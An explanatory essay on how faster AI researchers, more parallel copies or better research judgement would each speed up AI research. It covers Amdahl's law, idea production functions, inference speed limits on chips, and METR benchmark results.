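# Serial speed, parallel copies or better thinking: what each would add to the pace of research

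## What are the three routes, and how is a research speedup measured?

AI systems already do some research work, and AI companies use them to develop newer systems. A system able to do a researcher's whole job could outdo people by thinking faster, by running as many copies at once, or by thinking better. Serial speed is how much faster than a human one AI researcher works through steps that each depend on the one before. Parallel copies are instances of the same AI model working at the same time. Research quality is how good one researcher's ideas, choices and arguments are, at a given speed and number of copies. People who study the subject disagree about how much each would add to the pace of research, and so about how quickly AI might advance.

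A small AI research project might test a researcher's suspicion that a language model would learn more from the same text in a different order. She plans five rounds. In each, she spends eight weeks reading, thinking and writing code, then waits two weeks while trial models train. She uses the results of each round to decide what to try in the next. The project takes fifty weeks of wall-clock time, meaning calendar time.

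If she thought 50 times faster, her forty weeks of thinking would take four working days. The trial models would train at the same speed, so she would still wait ten weeks for them, and the project would take a little under eleven weeks.

If she instead had 49 equally able colleagues, the team could read fifty papers in a day, but somebody would then have to work out how the findings fit together, and nobody could study the results of round two before round two had run. With enough computer chips, the team could try many versions of round two alongside round one and throw most of them away. How much time the team saves depends on how much work it takes to keep fifty people informed and on the project's serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must come one after another.

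Another route is to replace her with a better researcher who works alone and at ordinary speed. This person may see from the early results that two rounds are enough, and finish in twenty weeks. Or they may know from the start that the effect disappears in large models, and spend the year on something else. This kind of judgement, which saves time spent waiting as well as time spent thinking, is called research taste. It is skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort, and in interpreting the results.

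### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do whatever a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a computer emulation of a whole human brain. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times human speed, and would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day at a million times. The outside world would seem to it almost to stand still. Even at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

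A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as much cleverer than us as we are than elephants or chimpanzees. Bostrom thinks an elephant's brain probably has more raw computing power than ours, so our advantage over elephants must come from how our brains work.

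An early version of the idea appeared in the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong" superhumanity. He asked whether a dog that thought for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight.

Of Bostrom's three forms, speed suits long chains of steps, and a collective suits work that splits into parts or needs many kinds of expertise. He tentatively ranked quality first, because some problems may defeat any number of ordinary minds. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have matched *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. The example is only partly relevant to research, much of which doesn't need the single voice that a novel does.

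*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, ranks speed against numbers more readily. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching will be barely faster than one. From this the guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. Groups bring a variety of approaches, but a fast mind could try different ones in turn. The comparison leaves out price, and one mind at ten times the speed may cost more or less to run than ten ordinary ones.

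### What "better algorithms" can buy

The price of running AI researchers depends largely on how many chips they need. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a model as good as the best human researcher, running at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At human speed the model would need a fifth of a chip, so the same ten chips could instead run fifty copies, and in practice somewhat more, because running the model slower uses the hardware more efficiently. If thinking longer makes the model's answers much better, the chips might instead run fewer but more capable researchers.

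A prediction that "better algorithms" will speed up research is ambiguous, because a lab can use a software advance in different ways. If the advance lets the lab run its AI researcher on a tenth of the chips, the lab can run more copies, faster copies (as far as the hardware allows) or more capable ones. Researchers mostly measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, which doesn't show which option a lab will choose. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three closely matching estimates, in which this requirement halves every six to eight months. These estimates hold performance fixed, so they don't describe a lab that uses the saved computing power for a more capable model.

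### What counts as a speedup

A research speedup is the number of years of normal progress that a field makes in one calendar year. A speedup of 4 means that the field makes four years of normal progress in one.

Greenblatt and Lifland use this measure to compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 technical staff and a year to work in. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than NormalCorp's median researcher. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and 200,000 staff, all of them world-class. They argue that if the step down to SlowCorp slows research by a factor of ten, the step up to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least as much, and their best guess is a factor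 of 20. These figures are intuitions, but the comparison shows that a speedup measures how long the normal organisation would have needed to do the same work.

Measuring a speedup in years of "normal" progress requires specifying which year's pace counts as normal. Greenblatt and Lifland expect progress to slow from about 2030 as the supply of chips grows less quickly, so the same burst of advances would equal fewer years of progress at the 2024 pace than at the 2031 pace.

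Output per researcher is a different quantity, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines by a trade. Suppose a company could give up its AI tools and in return have every employee do X hours of work in each hour, without tiring. The company's "serial labor acceleration" is the X at which it would be indifferent to this trade. Multiplying the headcount by the same X would be worth much less. An X of 4 makes progress less than four times as fast, because faster staff don't give the company more experiment compute, the computing power used for trial training runs and tests. To allow for this, Redwood Research raises X to the power 0.55, which makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast. It then attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, so AI progress as a whole is about 1.75 times as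 fast.

The productivity gain needed for a given speedup depends a good deal on what counts as progress. Kwa (2026), who adopts the same exponent, calculates that staff would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, while Redwood Research's figure is 5.3. The whole difference arises because Redwood Research includes bigger training runs in progress and Kwa includes only research and development.

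Lines of code are an even less direct measure of research speedup. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Neither number is a research speedup, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that code output is hard to map to research productivity. Converting the first into the second takes some simple mathematics.

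### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about jobs in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In the project above, thinking and coding took 80% of the time. Speeding them up 50-fold leaves 20% of the original time for the training runs and 1.6% for everything else, so the project finishes about 4.6 times faster. Infinite speed would only raise that to 5.

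The law assumes a fixed list of tasks. A researcher whose thinking takes almost no time might redesign the project to need three training runs instead of five, which would raise the maximum speedup. Much of the disagreement about fast AI researchers is over how far such redesign can go.

### The idea production function

Economists often describe the pace of discovery with a formula that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With a constant added to fix the units, it is

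dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology so far. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, R is the research effort at that moment, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is the constant.

The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much adding research effort, R, speeds up progress. Doubling R multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, fifty researchers make progress fifty times as fast as one; if λ is 0.5, they are about seven times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland assume a λ of 0.7 for a company growing from 800 staff to 4,000, and only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000.

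The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones pile up. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for a given number of researchers, so the workforce must grow to keep the rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady growth has taken ever more research effort, which means β is above 0. A sudden increase in researchers therefore raises the growth rate most at the start, and the effect fades as A grows.

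The three routes enter the formula in different places. Extra copies raise R, so they are subject to the penalty in λ. Extra speed can avoid that penalty. If the researchers and their experiments all ran 50 times faster, the same work would take a fiftieth of the time, so progress would be 50 times as fast whatever the value of λ. Quality is harder to place. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting effective AI researchers as C^γ K, where K is inference compute (the computing power that runs the models), C is the models' capability, and γ sets how much capability counts relative to compute. This measure is convenient, but it assumes an answer to Bostrom's question, because it implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Cunningham and colleagues concede that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood.

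### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, a producer minimizing costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Butter and margarine, Kwa's example, have a high σ because a baker who runs short of one can use the other. Land and water in wheat farming have a low σ. Greenblatt and Lifland note that a farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its crop, while a farm with a hundred times as much would gain little. They raise this as an objection to their own argument, because if AI research were like wheat farming, SlowCorp could suffer badly and AutomatedCorp could still gain very little.

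When σ is near 0, the scarcer input limits the pace of research, and when it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. Cunningham and colleagues judge the published estimates of σ for researchers and experiment compute to be inconclusive.

Kwa gives a formula for someone who divides a fixed working week between two kinds of task, one of which AI speeds up. At σ = 0 it turns into Amdahl's law. With the earlier numbers, 80% of the work going 50 times faster, it yields:

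| σ between the two kinds of task | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 |

The higher figures hold only if the person can do more of the fast task in place of the slow one. Someone waiting for a training run may not be able to do that.

### From lines of code to progress

Kwa applies the formula to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. At σ = 1, output per researcher then rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Other values of σ hardly change this result. If code is a poor replacement for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers will have shifted time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code implies that AI makes coding about 23 times faster. With the freed hours spent on other work, output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good replacement (σ = 2), researchers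 will have shifted time towards coding, so AI needs to make coding only 4.8 times faster, and output rises by a factor of 2.91.

Counting lines of code can overstate the speedup. In a trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise in code by 1.83, a value near the middle of that range, and allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code, which gives a gain of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code also has little value; for example, he describes colleagues redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. His central estimate is still about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Redwood Research had guessed 1.55 a few months earlier, although Anthropic's staff had estimated their own gain at around 4 in a company survey.

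To convert output per researcher into a research speedup, we again raise it to the power of 0.55. Kwa's 2.83 then becomes 1.77, which fits Anthropic's statement in spring 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress. But the exponent is Redwood Research's judgement, and Redwood also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, the same eightfold rise in code would mean a speedup of about 1.4 or 2.1.

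## How fast could one AI researcher run, and what would speed alone buy?

The researcher's 50-fold speedup in the fifty-week project was an assumption made for illustration. How fast a real AI researcher could run depends on how language models produce text and on how much total output the owner of the chips will give up for speed.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips run the text so far through all the model's layers, about a hundred in a large model. This is called a forward pass. Each layer needs the result of the layer before it, and each new token depends on the tokens already written, so the steps have to happen in order. Buying more chips lets a company run more copies of the model, but it does much less to speed up any one copy.

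### Where the delay comes from

Most of the work in a layer is multiplication by large tables of numbers, the model's parameters. The arithmetic is quick, and fetching the parameters from memory is slow. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read through its whole memory once, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates. Several chips can each hold a share of the parameters and read their shares at the same time, but then they have to combine their partial results, typically four times per layer. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token is

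2Lnt(√N − 1) + P/(NB)

L is the number of layers, n the number of exchanges per layer, t the time a message takes between neighbouring chips (about a millionth of a second), N the number of chips, P the size of the parameters in bytes and B the rate at which one chip reads its memory. As N rises, the chips spend less time reading and more time communicating, so beyond a certain point, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the best number is 26 H100s, which gives at most 234 tokens a second. With 100 chips, the formula gives only about 160.

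Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that, for models that use all their parameters on every token, speed falls with the square root of size, so a model 100 times as large writes a tenth as fast. To the extent that larger models think better, a company has to trade research quality against serial speed.

Other estimates of the maximum speed differ widely. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, estimated about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens a second, for a model of similar size to Llama 3 70B on A100s, the generation before the H100. He also calculated that a company willing to use its chips k times less efficiently could go k² times faster, until communication delays limited the speed. According to *Inference economics*, nobody sells much faster models because those delays become limiting early. *Processor clock speeds are not how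 fast AIs think* puts a single multiplication at no less than about 100 microseconds if the chip is to stay busy. At that rate, 200 multiplications in a row take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives only 50 tokens a second. The market in 2024 was closer to this lower estimate than to Steinhardt's, as the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second.

Engineers can raise the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this about doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, at a similar cost per token. Groq builds chips that read memory some 24 times as fast as an H100, but its service was only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia one, because faster memory does not reduce communication delays. Across three generations of Nvidia chips, Erdil finds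 that speed at a fixed cost per token rose about 25% per generation. If that pace holds, new chips alone will not make a given model ten times faster soon.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A chip that has fetched a set of parameters can apply them to many copies' texts at once, so operators group requests into batches. Steinhardt gives the example of a small network on a single A100. A pass over one text takes 330 microseconds, and the chip does useful arithmetic for about 0.5% of that time. A pass over 256 texts takes 400 microseconds, so the chip can run 256 copies at once, each about a fifth slower than a single copy running alone.

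Very fast copies need small batches spread over many chips, and so waste most of what the chips could do. Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B allow a direct comparison on the same 48 H100s, each rented at $2 an hour:

| Use of the 48 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups of 8 chips | 348 | 61 | about 21,200 | $1.31 |
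| One group of 48 chips | 1 | 122 | 122 | about $220 |

Doubling the speed of one researcher means giving up the other 347. This is the extreme case, in which the operator ignores cost, but the cost per token rises steeply well before that point. Erdil picks the setup in the upper row by assuming that customers value a token at least in proportion to the cube of its speed, since an exponent of about 3 fits the prices that companies charged in 2024. If that setup is the best one for such customers, making the copies 10% faster must raise the cost per token by at least a third, and doubling their speed must raise it at least eightfold. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the speed would therefore leave at most an eighth of the output.

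Slowing the copies down saves money only up to a point. Once the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy (about 300 texts on an H100), a larger batch makes every copy slower and no cheaper. An H100 that reads its entire memory for every token still writes about 41 tokens a second. Greenblatt and Lifland's trade of one copy at 50 times human speed for fifty copies at human speed or somewhat more therefore works only over part of the range. A company running near the maximum speed can get hundreds of copies by giving up half the speed, but one running near the cheapest speed gains nothing by slowing down further. The cheapest speed is already well above the rate at which people talk.

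### From tokens to working days

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. A copy that writes 61 tokens a second is about 20 times as fast. But current models do much of their thinking in hidden written reasoning before they answer or act. If a model writes three extra tokens of reasoning for every token that a person would need to put into words, its advantage falls from 20 times to 5. It can also work around the clock, which is equivalent to three eight-hour shifts a day. That raises the figure to 15, and working weekends would raise it further.

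By the same calculation, a copy would need to generate about 200 tokens a second to do 50 days' work in one day. Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, a model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, is 215 tokens a second. A 50-fold speedup is therefore near the limit of what H100s can do with a model of that kind, at a high price per token.

Speech is only a rough measure of how fast people think. People have thoughts they never put into words, so comparing a model's output with speech makes the model look faster than it is. But the comparison understates how fast a model reads, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel and get through a long paper in far less time than it would take to write one.

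### The case for speed

A researcher 50 times faster than her colleagues can do the work of fifty of them by taking their tasks in turn. She needs no meetings or briefings, and she starts the fortieth task knowing what happened in the first thirty-nine. Fifty ordinary researchers can't match her on a project of fifty steps where each step depends on the one before, because forty-nine of them will be waiting at any moment.

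The claim about memory needs qualifying for language models. At 200 tokens a second, a copy would write about six billion tokens in a year, and a context of 100,000 tokens (the text a model can see at one time) would hold about eight minutes of its work. It would have to keep notes and look things up in them, much as a team does, though the notes would come from an author who thinks as it does. A long context is also expensive, because the chips have to read each copy's stored context for every token and can't share that work across a batch. For Mistral Large 2, a French model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a context of 100,000 tokens adds at least $6 per million tokens written. Newer designs shrink the stored context, and DeepSeek-V3's is about a sixth of the size.

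### Problems that more processors cannot shorten

Computer scientists have formalized the idea that some work has to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, so several people could work at once, whereas in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more helpers.

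The formal definition uses circuits, whose width is the amount of work done at once and whose depth is the number of steps in a row. A problem counts as parallel if, as its size N grows, a circuit can solve it with width at most some fixed power of N and depth at most some fixed power of log N. For a million inputs, log N is about 20, so a few hundred steps might be enough. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume, as most computer scientists do, that some problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions are inherently serial. Their candidates include predicting where colliding billiard balls will end up. Ideal billiard balls can be arranged to imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting them would also work for any computation.

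A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't solve inherently serial problems once they get large enough. Writing out its reasoning lets a model solve these problems and follow long arguments, because each token adds another pass that builds on the previous ones. But generating tokens one at a time also makes language models slow.

How much this applies to research is less clear. The result concerns the worst case, and Liu and colleagues point out that most instances that arise in practice may have parallel solutions, or approximate ones that are good enough. They also exclude problems in which most of the work is searching through an enormous number of possibilities. Much research resembles this. Someone looking for a proof or a better training method may have thousands of ideas to try, and can divide them among as many copies as the chips can run.

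Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argues from the history of science that serial time matters. He imagines that learning how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years of continuous work, so the project can't finish in less than 25 years, however many people join. A researcher 50 times faster would finish one of these long pieces in six months.

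Soares made up the numbers, but he has examples in mind. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without someone withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them takes a new generation, trained in the field but not yet attached to its habits. Faster thinking would clearly shorten the years of withdrawal. It would less obviously help with the change of generation, since a researcher who thinks 50 times faster may hold on to the wrong concept for 50 times as many subjective years. A fresh copy of the AI, started without the old notes, might be better at replacing the concept.

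Others who work on the problem disagree about how serial it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, has argued several times that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject this, according to the forum discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. Neither side has measured the longest chain of steps in a real research programme.

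### What AI systems do with more time

Extra time helps a researcher little once they have run out of useful things to do with it. Vinge's dog is the extreme case, and AI systems' performance on longer runs gives some idea of how well they can use extra time.

Longer reasoning does well on short problems with definite answers. Liu and colleagues collect two comparisons from 2025. In one, a model used the same total number of tokens either to reason at greater length or to produce several shorter solutions and take a majority vote. Longer reasoning won consistently on four sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to olympiads. In the other, on graduate-level science questions, accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model ran out of context, while accuracy from voting levelled off. However, voting is a weak way to use many samples because it fails whenever the right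 answer is not the most common one, whereas one correct sample is enough if a computer can check the answers.

Two methods can use the same number of tokens and still take different amounts of time. Sixteen solutions of 1,000 tokens can run side by side and finish together, while one solution of 16,000 tokens takes sixteen times as long. So in these results, serial thinking uses computing power better but takes longer, and faster hardware would shorten the wait.

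The record is more mixed on research tasks, which last hours or months. METR's RE-Bench (2024), now mostly of historical interest, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained much less from the extra hours.

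Agents have improved greatly since then. METR now mainly reports time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours is predicted to succeed half the time at tasks that take the expert eight hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot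 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. It doesn't directly measure how long the agent ran or whether another day would have helped it. Still, an agent that stopped making progress after the equivalent of two hours could hardly have solved nearly all the tasks in METR's expanded set, so the early plateau in RE-Bench was probably a limit of 2024 models.

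The same round of tests found weaker results where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Speed helps more when an agent can check its own work, because it can keep trying until something passes. If it can't tell a good design from a bad one, running longer produces more designs but doesn't help it choose among them.

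Real projects inside companies may also be harder than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is partly due to the extrapolation, which estimates a model's horizon from its general capability score. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to assume that an agent can turn fifty subjective years into fifty years of research.

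### Can a fast thinker avoid the waiting?

Even a researcher who uses her time well has to wait for the outside world, and in the fifty-week project the training runs capped her speedup at a factor of 5. People who expect more from speed reply that the shares in Amdahl's law, meaning how much of the work can and can't be sped up, aren't fixed. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster gets nearly two years of thinking time during a two-week wait, and she could use it to plan so carefully that she needs fewer runs.

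Suppose she thinks ten times as much before each run in the project, and therefore needs only three runs instead of five. Each round now takes 1.6 weeks of thought and two weeks of waiting, so three rounds take 10.8 weeks, the same as the original five rounds took her at this speed. If the extra planning cut the number of runs to two, she would finish in 7.2 weeks, about seven times faster than the original researcher. At 500 times human speed, three carefully planned runs take six and a half weeks, against ten for five ordinary ones. Extra planning therefore helps more as researchers get faster, but the remaining runs still limit the overall speedup to a factor of 8.3 with three runs and 25 with one.

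Thinking can replace an experimental run only when the answer follows from what is already known. A careful researcher will sometimes notice that an old result settles the question, or that a bug would make the run worthless. In other cases, the run is the quickest way to find out. Training a model is a long chain of small updates, each starting from the result of the last, so predicting exactly where it will end may take as much computing as running it. Rough predictions are often enough, and researchers already make them by training small models and extrapolating to larger ones. Fast planning therefore seems more likely to make runs shorter and more informative than to eliminate them.

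This kind of planning depends on judgement about experiments, which was the models' weakest area in METR's tests. If a model designs poor evaluations at ordinary speed, it isn't obvious how thinking for longer would help it design good ones, so for now the reply depends on better judgement as much as on greater speed.

A fast researcher could also work on other projects during the wait. According to METR's progress report, many software developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at the same time, which has made it hard to measure how long any one task takes. By switching between projects, the researcher would finish many more of them in a year, but each would still take almost eleven weeks and need chips for its own training runs.

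## What would more researchers of the same ability buy?

A company that has made its AI researcher as fast as its chips allow can still run more copies of it. If a model could do an expert researcher's job at about the running cost of today's models, one company could have far more researchers than the thousands that leading companies now employ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to write about ten trillion tokens a day. In the RE-Bench tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher.

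How much a staff of that size would speed up progress depends on the parallelization exponent, λ. Published estimates range from about 0.2 to above 1.

### Why twice the staff may not make twice the progress

Doubling the number of researchers and their equipment doesn't guarantee at least twice as much progress, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A bakery that doubles its bakers, ovens and flour can bake at least twice as many loaves by doing the same thing twice. But a second copy of a paper describing an algorithm adds almost nothing to the first, so a second research team helps only if it does something different.

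Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. On average, ten researchers will explore nearly ten different ideas. A hundred will explore 63 and two hundred will explore 87, so the second hundred people increase the total by only 37%. Identical copies could do worse, because they will tend to pick the same ideas after reading the same papers. Trammell thinks Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. But a company can give each of its copies a different idea from a list, which nobody can do for human researchers scattered across rival laboratories. Rival companies that keep their results secret would still repeat each other's work.

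Larger teams also need more communication, as Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a team has to keep up with everyone else, ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, describes Brooks's law as communication overhead that grows with the square of team size. If each person spends 12 minutes of a forty-hour week on each colleague, everyone in a team of fifty loses about a quarter of the week, and everyone in a team of a hundred loses about half. Doubling the team from fifty to a hundred then raises its output by only a third, and a team of two hundred would spend almost all its time communicating. Real organisations avoid this by dividing into groups, but then some people miss information they could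 have used.

Brooks's own version of the law was that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", partly because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers. AI copies largely avoid this delay, since a new copy can start with everything in an existing copy's context. But they still have to keep up with each other's results. A thousand copies writing 61 tokens a second each would fill a 100,000-token context in under two seconds, so each copy can read only a tiny part of what the others produce.

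A company that hires quickly soon runs out of candidates as good as its present staff, so the thousandth recruit adds less than the tenth. Copies of a model don't have this problem because they are all equally able, but they still have to wait for the results of experiments, just as people do.

### What the history of research can identify

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ was 1 and β was 0, so doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of growth. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not sped up. In his equation, this could be because the extra researchers duplicated each other's work (λ below 1) or because the remaining ideas were harder to find (β above 0).

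*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, has the best-known data on this. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace has grown 18-fold. Over forty years, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times. These numbers imply that β is about 0.21 if λ is 1, or about 0.10 if λ is 0.5, and the equation fits equally well in both cases.

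A period of steady growth therefore reveals the ratio of λ to β, which is the returns to research, r, but not λ itself. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe how Bloom and his colleagues estimate this ratio directly, by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio isn't enough to predict the effect of a sudden, large increase in copies. A thousandfold increase in researchers would at first make chip progress 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and the last forty years would have looked the same in either case.

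Other economists have estimated λ statistically, from differences between countries, industries and years. In a meta-analysis of these studies, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average of around 0.2. At that value, a thousandfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only fourfold. The average was higher among studies that measured effort by labour and lower among studies of only rich countries.

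Some of this low average probably comes from poor data. Researchers often measure research effort by the number of patents, and Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can alter that number without altering the amount of research. Progress then appears not to respond to effort, and the estimate of λ comes out too low. Random errors in measuring effort generally have the same result. Erdil and colleagues add that often no available measure of effort explains progress significantly better than setting λ to 0, which would mean that research effort made no difference. That can't be right, so a very low estimate may be due more to poor measurement than to research being hard to divide among people.

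Estimates of λ for AI research are at the other extreme. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used publications to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40, at which doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that the extra chips made possible. That is a simpler explanation than the advantages a larger community may have, such as more specialists to learn from. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. With a constant rate, as with computer chips, the data are much more informative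 about r than about λ.

Human data may also make λ look too low for AI copies, because average ability may fall as more researchers are hired. Economists often measure research effort as spending divided by wages, to allow for differences in what researchers cost. According to Erdil and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2023) argue that even this adjustment may not be enough, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If each doubling of the number of researchers lowered their average ability by 10%, for example, twice as many people would supply only 1.8 times the effort. A λ of 0.5 measured by counting heads would then correspond to about 0.59 for researchers of constant ability, and a thousandfold increase in copies would make progress 59 times as fast instead of 32.

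### Software projects and research teams

Software projects give more direct measurements, though they involve engineering more than discovery. Barry Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), fitted formulas to 63 projects. Total effort rose with program size to a power between 1.05 and 1.20, and calendar time rose with effort to a power between 0.32 and 0.38. Together, the formulas imply that the rate at which projects produced code rose with average staff to a power between about 0.75 and 0.92.

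These exponents come from comparing small programs with large ones, and a large program has more parts that people can write separately. The exponent for adding people to a program of fixed size should be lower, and for Brooks's late projects it was negative. AI research resembles both cases, because a company with more researchers can open new lines of work, which is like writing a larger program, but may also want one particular result sooner.

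A different question is how the size of a scientific team affects the kind of work it does. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored a work as more disruptive if later works cited it without also citing its sources, which presumably means it had displaced what came before. By this measure, small teams were more disruptive, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

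Critics object that the score depends on citation habits. A paper with a long reference list is more likely to have a reference in common with the papers that cite it, which makes it look less disruptive whatever its content. Teams also choose their size to suit the problem, so splitting a large team into small ones wouldn't necessarily make its work more original. In any case, λ concerns the total number of researchers, and a company with a million copies could organise them as 200,000 teams of five.

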